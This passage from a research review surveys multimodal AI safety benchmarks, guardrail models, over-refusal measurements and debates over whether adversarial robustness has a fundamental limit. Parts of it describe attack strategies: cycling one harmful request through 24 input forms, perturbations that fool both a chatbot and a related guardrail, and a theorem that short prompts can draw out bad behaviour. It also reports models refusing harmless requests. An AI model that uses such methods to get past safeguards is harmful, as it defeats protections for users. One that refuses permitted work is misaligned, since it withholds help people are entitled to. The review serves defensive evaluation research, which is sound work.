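| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 | Image, text (0.19) |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 | Image, audio, text (0.24) |

Unified-IO 2 has the best consistency score because it is unsafe in every form.

Seven of the eleven models were least safe on a joint audio-visual form. This is weak evidence, because half of the 24 forms are joint and chance alone would produce five or six such models. The average rates of harmful answers are more convincing, since they were higher with three modalities than with two for ten of the eleven models and hardly changed for the other.

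It is less clear that the combination itself causes the problem. In a separate test on four of the forms, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 62.3% of requests written in an image, 49.8% of spoken requests and 61.3% of requests presented both ways at once. For this model, adding speech to the image barely changed the rate of harmful answers.

The published safety scores for Gemini 3 Pro also look too high. On joint inputs, it gave harmful answers 27.5% of the time and refused 63.5% of the time. Those rates give a score of about 0.64, but the paper lists 0.75. Averaging over the 12 forms can't explain the difference, because the average can't exceed 0.70 with those rates. The paper ranks Gemini 3 Pro level with Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, although Gemini 2.5 Pro has lower harmful-answer rates.

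Pan and colleagues then trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on existing safety data. Its safety score on joint inputs rose from 0.28 to at most 0.47 with text-only data, and to 0.65 and 0.67 with two sets of image-text data. The image-text data contained no sound, yet it raised the score on spoken requests from 0.40 to more than 0.70, so some of the safety training transferred to speech. But the model still gave harmful answers to 20–25% of joint requests. Converting the training data into joint form improved safety only slightly more, so a shortage of matching examples is probably not the only cause.

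Every request in the benchmark is harmful, so a model that refused all requests would get a perfect score for both safety and consistency. Measuring how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests requires a test that also includes safe inputs.

### Danger that comes only from the combination

Omni-SafetyBench presents the same harmful request in different forms. Other dangers arise only when inputs are combined. For example, a user might show an assistant a picture of a walnut cake, play a recording of a child mentioning a nut allergy, and type "Can I give her a slice?" Each input is harmless on its own, but answering yes would be dangerous.

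Stable encoders don't solve this problem, because neither input has been altered. The embeddings correctly represent a picture of a cake and a recording of a child talking about an allergy. Even with a guarantee that no attack can move either embedding, the model might still say yes.

Checking each input separately doesn't work either, even if the checker adds up its suspicions. Suppose there is also a cheesecake without nuts, a walnut cake without dairy, and a second child who is allergic to milk. Let a₁ and a₂ be the suspicion scores for the walnut cake and the cheesecake, and b₁ and b₂ the scores for the nut allergy and the milk allergy. The checker raises an alarm when the sum is above a threshold t. It needs

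a₁ + b₁ > t and a₂ + b₂ > t

for the two dangerous pairs, and

a₁ + b₂ ≤ t and a₂ + b₁ ≤ t

for the two safe ones. Adding the first two conditions gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2t, and adding the last two gives the opposite, so no choice of scores works. The model has to process the inputs together, and that is the stage at which the mathematical guarantees weaken.

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,196 scenarios in which safety depends on the context as a whole. Each has a generated image, a generated sound clip and an utterance that the model receives as text. Nearly all the scenarios come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in only one or two conditions. The model has to classify each scenario as safe or unsafe, so guessing would score 50%.

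The eight models averaged between 55.2% and 64.5%. The table shows how often two of the best recognised safe and unsafe scenarios.

| Type of harm | Gemini 2.5 Flash, safe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unsafe | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, safe | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78.6% | 80.6% | 92.6% | 69.3% |
| Property damage | 59.3% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 66.6% |
| Social harm | 62.6% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 22.6% |
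| Illegal harm | 32.6% | 73.3% | 28.6% | 67.1% |

Both models missed most cases of social harm, such as bullying and discrimination, and wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the safe scenarios in the illegal category.

To find the cause, Luong and colleagues compared three models' written reasoning with the conditions that made each scenario safe or unsafe. In every category, the reasoning mentioned fewer than half of those conditions. The models tended to describe the scene in general terms and leave out the details that mattered.

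When the researchers described the conditions in words instead of presenting them as pictures and sounds, the three models recognised at least 98% of the unsafe scenarios, but their accuracy on safe scenarios fell by 17 to 46 percentage points. One scenario labelled safe involved a driver, a text notification and a voice command, and all three models called it unsafe. That label is debatable because handling messages by voice can also distract a driver, so some of the measured false alarms may be reasonable disagreements.

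In a further test, models received the picture, sound and utterance along with two written rules, one describing the safe version and one the unsafe version, and only had to choose the rule that fitted. Accuracy was still just 65–74%. Being given the rules helped, but the models often couldn't tell whether what the rules described was present in the inputs.

### Teaching models to reason or ask

One response is to train the model's reasoning. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, collected 4,779 examples in which a safe image and a safe text have an unsafe joint meaning, each with a written chain of reasoning that identifies the danger. Their method, SRPO, takes each step of a reasoning chain and samples continuations until it has one that ends safely and one that doesn't. Training then minimises, up to a scaling factor,

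log(1 + p(unsafe continuation) / p(safe continuation))

which makes the safe continuation more likely at the point where the two diverge. A second term trains the model to reproduce the reference reasoning.

On a difficult part of the USBBench safety test, SRPO cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 75.3% to 42.4%. On MSSBench, where a situation's safety depends on context, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 73.9%.

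Better reasoning can't supply a fact that the user left out. If the person with the walnut cake doesn't say who will eat it, the assistant has to guess or ask. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, removed the deciding fact from the earlier examples to make 3,912 ambiguous ones, and trained a model to ask about it. Their method, SAFE-PRO, computes a signal at each reasoning step:

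u = 0.5 × uncertainty + 0.5 × risk

Uncertainty and risk both run from 0 to 1. Uncertainty comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, and a small network estimates risk from the model's internal state. The model asks a question when u reaches 0.65.

In the test dialogues, SAFE-PRO gave simulated users with unsafe intentions an unsafe answer 15.8% of the time, compared with 41.2% for SRPO, which can't ask questions. SAFE-PRO asked an average of 0.62 questions per dialogue. On a separate test, it refused 19.7% of harmless requests, compared with 38.4% for SRPO and 24.6% for the original model. SRPO had therefore made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, which the 2025 results had not shown.

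SAFE-PRO has an advantage in the dialogue test because its training and test examples come from the same source. Cai, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model never asks when it is completely certain, because uncertainty is then 0 and u can't exceed 0.5 even at maximum risk. The simulated users also admit to an unsafe intention when the model asks about it, but a real attacker could lie, which would matter whenever the same answer serves both a safe and an unsafe purpose. Both methods cover only images and text, so neither has been tested on a case like the spoken allergy.

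### Separate checking models

A developer can use a second model, called a guardrail, to check each input before a chatbot answers, instead of retraining the chatbot. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents guardrails for text, images, video and audio, trained on more than 210,000 examples. Each guardrail labels an input safe or unsafe, names the type of violation and explains its decision.

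Zhu and colleagues checked whether this ability carries over by training versions of the model on three modalities and testing them on the fourth. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of unsafe inputs that a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The average score was 79.4 for modalities missing from training and 81.8 for those included. These averages evidently omit audio, where both scores were about 65. With audio, they would be 75.8 and 77.5, a similarly small gap. Zhu and colleagues also tested text paired with images, video or audio, but no combinations of three modalities.

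*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of OmniGuard and 13 other systems on a much larger set of 183,977 samples from 37 sources. Seven of the systems were general models instructed to act as guardrails. About 22% of the samples were harmless, so the test measured false alarms as well as missed dangers.

The table shows results for six of the systems. The second column covers pairs of a safe image and a safe text that are unsafe together. The third averages results on four sets of ordinary harmless inputs. The fourth covers harmless images with harmless instructions worded like known jailbreaks, and the last covers requests with blank images in place of the originals.

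| System | Combined dangers caught | Ordinary inputs flagged | Jailbreak-like wording flagged | Blank images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 7% | 37% | 0% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 26.5% | 74% | 0% |
| MultiGuard | 51% | 4% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 65.5% | 79% | 99% |

On average, the 15 systems caught only 39% of the combined dangers. OmniGuard-7B rarely raised false alarms but missed 92% of these dangers. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught more than two-thirds of them, but it also flagged almost every blank image and 93% of the pictures in one ordinary dataset, so its high detection rate is weak evidence that it recognised the danger.

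Training general models as guardrails also caused more false alarms. It raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's average detection rate on jailbreaks from 33% to 81%, but the share of masked or harmless inputs that the model handled correctly in the two false-alarm tests fell by an average of about 31 percentage points.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden in practice when harmful inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches 90% of harmful inputs but also flags 1.5% of harmless ones (MiMo-V2.5's rate on ordinary inputs). In 100,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,500, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

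Wang, Chen and colleagues also measured detection for the same nine input combinations as Omni-SafetyBench. On average, the systems caught 86% of harmful inputs in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio, but only 42% in video alone. With text added to the video, they caught 76%, and with text and audio they caught 93%.

Joint inputs were therefore the easiest for guardrails to detect, although they drew the most harmful answers from chatbots. One likely reason is that the joint samples repeat the harmful content in more than one modality, which gives the guardrail several chances to detect it. The guardrails may also flag complicated inputs more often, whether or not they are harmful. The detection rates can't rule this out because they come without false-alarm rates for the same combinations.

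### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety tests of their newest models, but they do not categorize the tests by input combination. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on malicious coding and computer use, influence operations, and prompt injection, in which material the model reads contains hostile instructions. The model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had the best result up to then on a prompt-injection benchmark from the outside company Gray Swan. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate reports for products including GPT-Live-1.1, ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-6 Cyber.

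An agent that operates a computer can encounter a hostile instruction as text on a web page or as words in a screenshot. A single success rate for prompt injection could combine a very low rate for text with a much higher one for screenshots. To compare the rates, a developer would have to test the same instructions as text, in images, in speech and in combinations of these, and publish a rate for each.

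As a safeguard for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI used a multimodal model to check all text and images sent to the image generator, and to check the finished picture before the user saw it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the later version has the same foundations with added safeguards.

When the danger comes from a combination of inputs, checking the generated image has an advantage because the checker doesn't have to predict what the inputs will produce together. The advantage is smaller for a chatbot, because its reply can seem harmless on its own. A checker can recognise the danger in "Yes, give her a slice" only if it also has the input picture and recording.

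Outside researchers have published some results by input combination for Google's models. The four closed models that Pan and colleagues tested were all Gemini models, because only Gemini's interface accepted sound, pictures and text together. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, lists GPT-6 Astra as accepting text and images, so it could be tested on text alone, images alone, and both together. None of the three benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.1, and the newest Gemini models in them are from the Gemini 3 series.

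### Attackers who adapt

All three benchmarks use inputs prepared in advance. Pan and colleagues state that theirs contains no adversarial jailbreaks. Omni-UBench has 22 kinds of jailbreak, but they come from existing collections, and nobody adjusted them to defeat the 15 systems tested.

A fixed test can prove that a model has a weakness, but passing the test doesn't prove that an attacker will fail to find one. If a model gave no harmful answers to 972 requests, its true failure rate on similar requests would very likely be below about 0.3%. But an attacker doesn't pick requests at random and can keep changing a request until it works.

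An attacker can try the same request in all 24 forms without inventing a new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the fewest harmful answers overall, gave harmful answers to 16.8% of the requests it understood in the form where it was least safe. If it failed on the same requests in every form, the attacker's success rate would stay at about 17%. If failures in different forms were independent, at least one form would succeed for about 92% of requests. The published averages don't show where between these figures the true rate lies. Because every request exists in all 24 forms, researchers could calculate it from the individual results.

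None of these benchmarks optimises small perturbations against the model being tested, as an attacker could. Results on prepared inputs may therefore be a poor guide to how the model would withstand such an attack, just as a simple attack made FARE look more robust than it was. A guardrail makes an attack harder because the input has to get past two models, but the two may share a weakness. Zhu and colleagues built OmniGuard from Qwen2.5-Omni, so a developer who used it to protect a Qwen2.5-Omni chatbot would be relying on two closely related models. Perturbations often transfer between related encoders, so one altered picture or recording might fool both.

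A test with an adaptive attacker would set a budget for each modality and let the attacker search for perturbations in every input combination, with the guardrail switched on. It would also need harmless inputs, so that a system couldn't pass by blocking everything.

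## The case for a fundamental limit and the case for an engineering problem

No model tested so far is robust across all combinations of inputs, and researchers disagree about why. Some expect the difficulty to persist whatever developers try. Others blame weak methods, poor tests and a lack of effort outside vision. They disagree partly because "fundamental" can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

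A robust shared representation could be impossible in principle, for models of any size or design. It could be impossible only with present training methods, in which case a better method might achieve it. Or it could be possible but require an unacceptable amount of computation or loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

These claims need different evidence. Only a proof can establish that robustness is impossible in principle, and its assumptions have to fit the systems people build. A long run of failed defences is good evidence about present methods but little evidence about untried ones. Claims about the drawbacks of robustness depend on the size of those drawbacks, which researchers can measure and which may shrink.

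### The record in vision

The most common argument for a limit is historical. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar et al. point out that robust computer vision remains unsolved after years of intensive research, and write that "it is unclear why the story for multimodal LLMs would be any different".

Defences against adversarial attacks have a poor record. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing a defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks later got past. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small perturbations as "largely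 unsolved".

Robustness across all combinations of input modalities includes the case where an image is the only input, so it is at least as hard to achieve as robust vision.

The record of broken defences is weak evidence that robustness is impossible in principle, because it shows only how particular defences failed, and many of those were never promising. According to Schwinn and colleagues, most were ad hoc methods, and critics often broke them with standard attacks that already existed at the time. Adversarial training has held up better and has slowly improved. The record is still a good reason to doubt the next announced defence, and fairly good evidence that present methods are limited.

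### Useful features that are easy to alter

A second argument is a possible explanation for the record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that models are vulnerable because they learn patterns in pictures that people don't notice but that do predict the label. A small perturbation can reverse many of these patterns.

In their definition, a feature f turns a picture x into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each picture:

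average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but fragile. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the model learns fragile features as well as robust ones.

To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model gave it a different label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture could be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained new models on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on normal ones, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

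| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing because the visible content of each picture there consistently pointed to the wrong label, so the new models could only have done well on normal pictures by learning from the perturbations.

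Contrastive training similarly encourages shared encoders to use patterns whether or not people can perceive them, because any pattern that helps match a picture with its caption or a sound with its video lowers the loss. This account also helps explain why attacks transfer between related encoders, since models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features.

But the account implies that robustness reduces accuracy on clean pictures, and the reduction may be small. Suppose a visible shape gives the right label 90% of the time and a fragile texture does so 95% of the time. A model that classifies by texture scores 95% on clean pictures and 0% if an attacker can always reverse the texture. A model that classifies by shape scores 90% in both conditions, so it is five points less accurate on clean pictures. If the shape were always right, robustness would not reduce accuracy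 at all. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting of this kind, where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Fragile features also aren't the only cause of vulnerability, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses "adversarial bugs" to mean attacks that exploit blind spots in one set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Developers might remove such bugs without giving up useful information, so the case for an unavoidable loss of accuracy is weaker if bugs cause a larger share of the vulnerability.

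### Prompting a model into behaviour it rarely shows

The argument that comes closest to impossibility in principle is a theorem about language models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P gives the probability of any text, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem states that if α is above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, to within a margin ε on a scale from −1 to 1. A sufficient length for the prompt, in sentences, is

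(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how easily one can tell from a sentence drawn from P₋ which of the two components produced it. On average, each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least about e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, three such sentences multiply the odds by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, which makes the bad component the more likely one.

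Safety training adds little protection because the prompt length depends on the logarithm of α. When β is 5, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds log(1,000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest, from experiments with Llama models, that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the prompt would then need between one and seven sentences. They couldn't extract a real bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. A few sentences were enough to change the original model's behaviour, roughly as the formula predicts.

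The theorem applies only to a model with a component that stays harmful sentence after sentence and keeps a fixed weight in the mixture. A model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever came before, has no such component, and no prompt can raise that probability. People often leave out this condition when they summarise the theorem as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with non-zero probability.

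The assumption is a reasonable description of real language models, which tend to continue in the manner of the text they receive and are useful largely because of this. The theorem does not establish whether developers can build a model that follows its context in general but ignores it for harmful behaviour.

The theorem also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that nothing outside the model intervenes. Wolf and colleagues extend it to systems that generate n answers and return the best one, which adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt. This extension assumes the system must return one of its answers, so it doesn't cover a filter that can reject all of them. The result also doesn't cover methods that steer the model's internal vectors during use, which they recommend exploring.

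The theorem limits a multimodal model's behaviour, not its shared representation. Its prompts are ordinary typed sentences, so it would apply equally to a chatbot whose encoders were perfectly robust to perturbation. Accepting images and audio doesn't help the defender, since an attacker who can still send text can use the same prompt. It could also weaken one possible safeguard, a limit on prompt length, because images can contain text too.

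### What more computation buys

The engineering side can point to robust accuracy that rises with data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of generated pictures and fitted an equation for the loss. With training pictures of perfect quality, one version is

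L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The equation showed that earlier researchers had used models that were too large for their training data. With a better balance, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record under AutoAttack from 71% to 74%.

The same equation also supports the other side. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains, and its fitted value corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but it makes a strong case that scaling the 2024 methods would take too much compute.

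The predicted 90% ceiling seems to come mostly from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record model and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. If people got all the other pictures right, they would average about 90% on the full test, which matches the ceiling. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the model scored 79.5% and people 96.5%.

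This is the invariance problem again, at a smaller perturbation budget than in the earlier examples. The pictures are so small that a perturbation of 8/255 is apparently enough to change what some of them show. The attacks also targeted the model, and nobody searched for the perturbations that would best fool a person, so the 96.5% figure for people doesn't measure human robustness under attack. Still, a gap of 17 points on valid pictures leaves considerable room for better methods.

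Ordinary scaling, without adversarial training, has helped less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The tests used masks, noise, style changes and similar alterations, not perturbations optimised against each model, which would have been harder to resist.

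McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory as Bartoldson, later tested whether more computation at inference could help a model resist attacks. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, they gave LLaVA a picture and a written instruction that contradicted the attacker's aim, such as a reminder that the ball in the picture is round. Repeating the reminder is a crude way to use more computation. They counted the steps a white-box attack needed to produce the attacker's answer, up to a limit of 100, and averaged the counts over 12 tests.

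| Model | 16/255, no reminder | 16/255, five reminders | 64/255, no reminder | 64/255, five reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| With a FARE encoder | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| With web-scale adversarial training | Attack failed | Attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The reminders helped most where the model was already robust. An attacker can easily run more than 100 steps, so the counts show that the attack became harder, not that the model was safe. The successful attacks are more informative. The original LLaVA answered "cube" for a ball covered in faint noise, but the most robust model did so only when the perturbation made the ball visibly cube-like. Its remaining mistakes were closer to ones a person might make.

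McDonald and colleagues also let models reason step by step about 200 pictures with perturbations prepared on other models. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust LLaVA, about the same as on clean pictures, and from 38.0% to 44.5% for the original. They conclude that only robust models benefited significantly, but the gains were 22 and 13 pictures, so this test alone doesn't separate the two models very clearly. Very large ordinary models did worse. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, which has 72 billion parameters, rose from 13.0% to 18.0% on a harder version of the test. So far, reasoning seems to supplement robust training rather than replace it.

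### Encoders that have had little robust training

Most of the failures and most of the progress so far involve pictures. The largest gains for chatbots came from adversarial pretraining, whereas the experiments on sound, video and thermal images only adjusted encoders that had already been trained. Poor results for those modalities may therefore reflect a lack of effort. Anwar and colleagues treat attacks through modalities other than text as an open research direction.

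A sceptic can answer that a lack of attempts doesn't show that they would succeed. Lu's training helped LanguageBind's audio encoder far less than its image encoder, although the training budgets for the two encoders aren't comparable.

Gradients are much less useful for finding strong attacks on text than on images or sound. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automatic methods do. Developers therefore mostly train models against known attacks, which leaves the models vulnerable to new ones. Most shared spaces are anchored to text, so progress on sound alone wouldn't settle whether the limit is fundamental.

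Anwar and colleagues ask whether a multimodal model can be robust without solving the problem for each modality separately. For systems that only compare embeddings, the encoder-by-encoder bound shows that solving it for each modality would be enough. The bound doesn't show that this is necessary, and a system with several intact inputs can sometimes work without the attacked one.

### Securing the system around the model

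Developers may not need a robust representation if they can catch its failures. Anwar and colleagues suggest that safeguards around a model might provide practical protection even if the model itself remains vulnerable. In the early tests they cite, rewording each prompt before the model received it, or rejecting prompts that looked like gibberish, stopped many automatically generated attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues give a reason why this could work better for chatbots than it did for image classifiers. A classifier outputs only a label, and the label "car" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A chatbot outputs text, and a second model can detect dangerous instructions in that text whatever input produced it. The finding that refusal mechanisms remain intact in several multimodal models is also encouraging, because developers can strengthen a mechanism that already exists.

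The first of two serious objections is that attackers adapt. Rando and colleagues recall that researchers once hoped to detect adversarial images from a network's internal vectors, but that later attacks defeated those detectors. They accept that layered safeguards protect users in practice, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Fewer reported failures might only mean that fewer people can look for them. An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions whose answers all look innocent.

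The other objection is that an output filter can recognise a harmful answer more easily than a wrong one. If an altered picture ranks first in thousands of searches, or makes a driving system miss a pedestrian, nothing in the output looks dangerous. A safeguard would need another source of information, such as a second sensor, to catch the error. Securing the system is therefore a promising defence against jailbreaks, but a much less complete one for search and perception.

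### Whether researchers have measured the right thing

Schwinn and colleagues attribute much of the slow progress to how researchers choose goals and measure results. In their view, the field pursued better benchmark scores without testing defences rigorously, and work on language models risks repeating the mistake with vaguer goals. Benchmarks mix different harms in one score, the language models that judge answers make errors, and companies change their products without notice.

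Measurements of robustness can be badly wrong. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found bugs in the evaluation of Sabre, a defence published at a major security conference. Fixing them took changes to between one and three lines of code, and the defence then failed. The paper asks how researchers can judge complex commercial systems if they can't tell a defence with 90% robustness from one with none.

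Two simple checks catch some of these errors. A larger attack budget should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with no limit should succeed every time. The first check exposes the problem with the calibration heads, whose accuracy rose with the budget. The second check is less useful for chatbots, because current automatic attacks often fail even when they can use any text.

As a remedy, Schwinn and colleagues propose studying narrower problems with clear answers. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the key, so nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is. This approach would suit multimodal models well because researchers could let the attacker alter the picture, the sound, the text or any combination, and compare the success rates directly.

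Better measurement alone can't solve the problem. CIFAR-10 has had a fixed perturbation budget, a standard attack and a public leaderboard since 2020, yet the best model in 2024 still failed on a quarter of the images. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems, but they are more pessimistic, arguing that if researchers can't solve these, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. Schwinn and colleagues concede that success on simplified tests could also give false confidence about real attacks.

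### Observations that would count against each side

The strongest evidence against a fundamental limit would be a model that kept nearly all its clean accuracy under attack. A developer could give the image, sound and text encoders of one model the kind of adversarial pretraining that has worked best for pictures, then let outsiders with full access to the model attack all seven combinations of the three modalities. If accuracy stayed within a few points of the clean score through several years of adaptive attacks, on inputs that people still recognised, the record in vision would no longer be a good guide. The result would also show that models can give up fragile features with little loss of accuracy. The argument from the theorem would be weaker if a useful chatbot had a small but measurable rate of harmful answers that didn't rise as attackers wrote longer prompts.

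The engineering case would be weaker if accuracy on sound levelled off far below human performance even after developers had increased robust training tenfold several times and removed altered recordings that people could no longer identify. Lack of effort would then be a poor explanation for the gap. The argument that the system can be secured would be weaker if outside attackers who knew every safeguard kept defeating each new version with few resources. Neither test requires a new theory, but the second requires companies to give researchers versions of their systems that stay unchanged during testing, and enough access to attack them.
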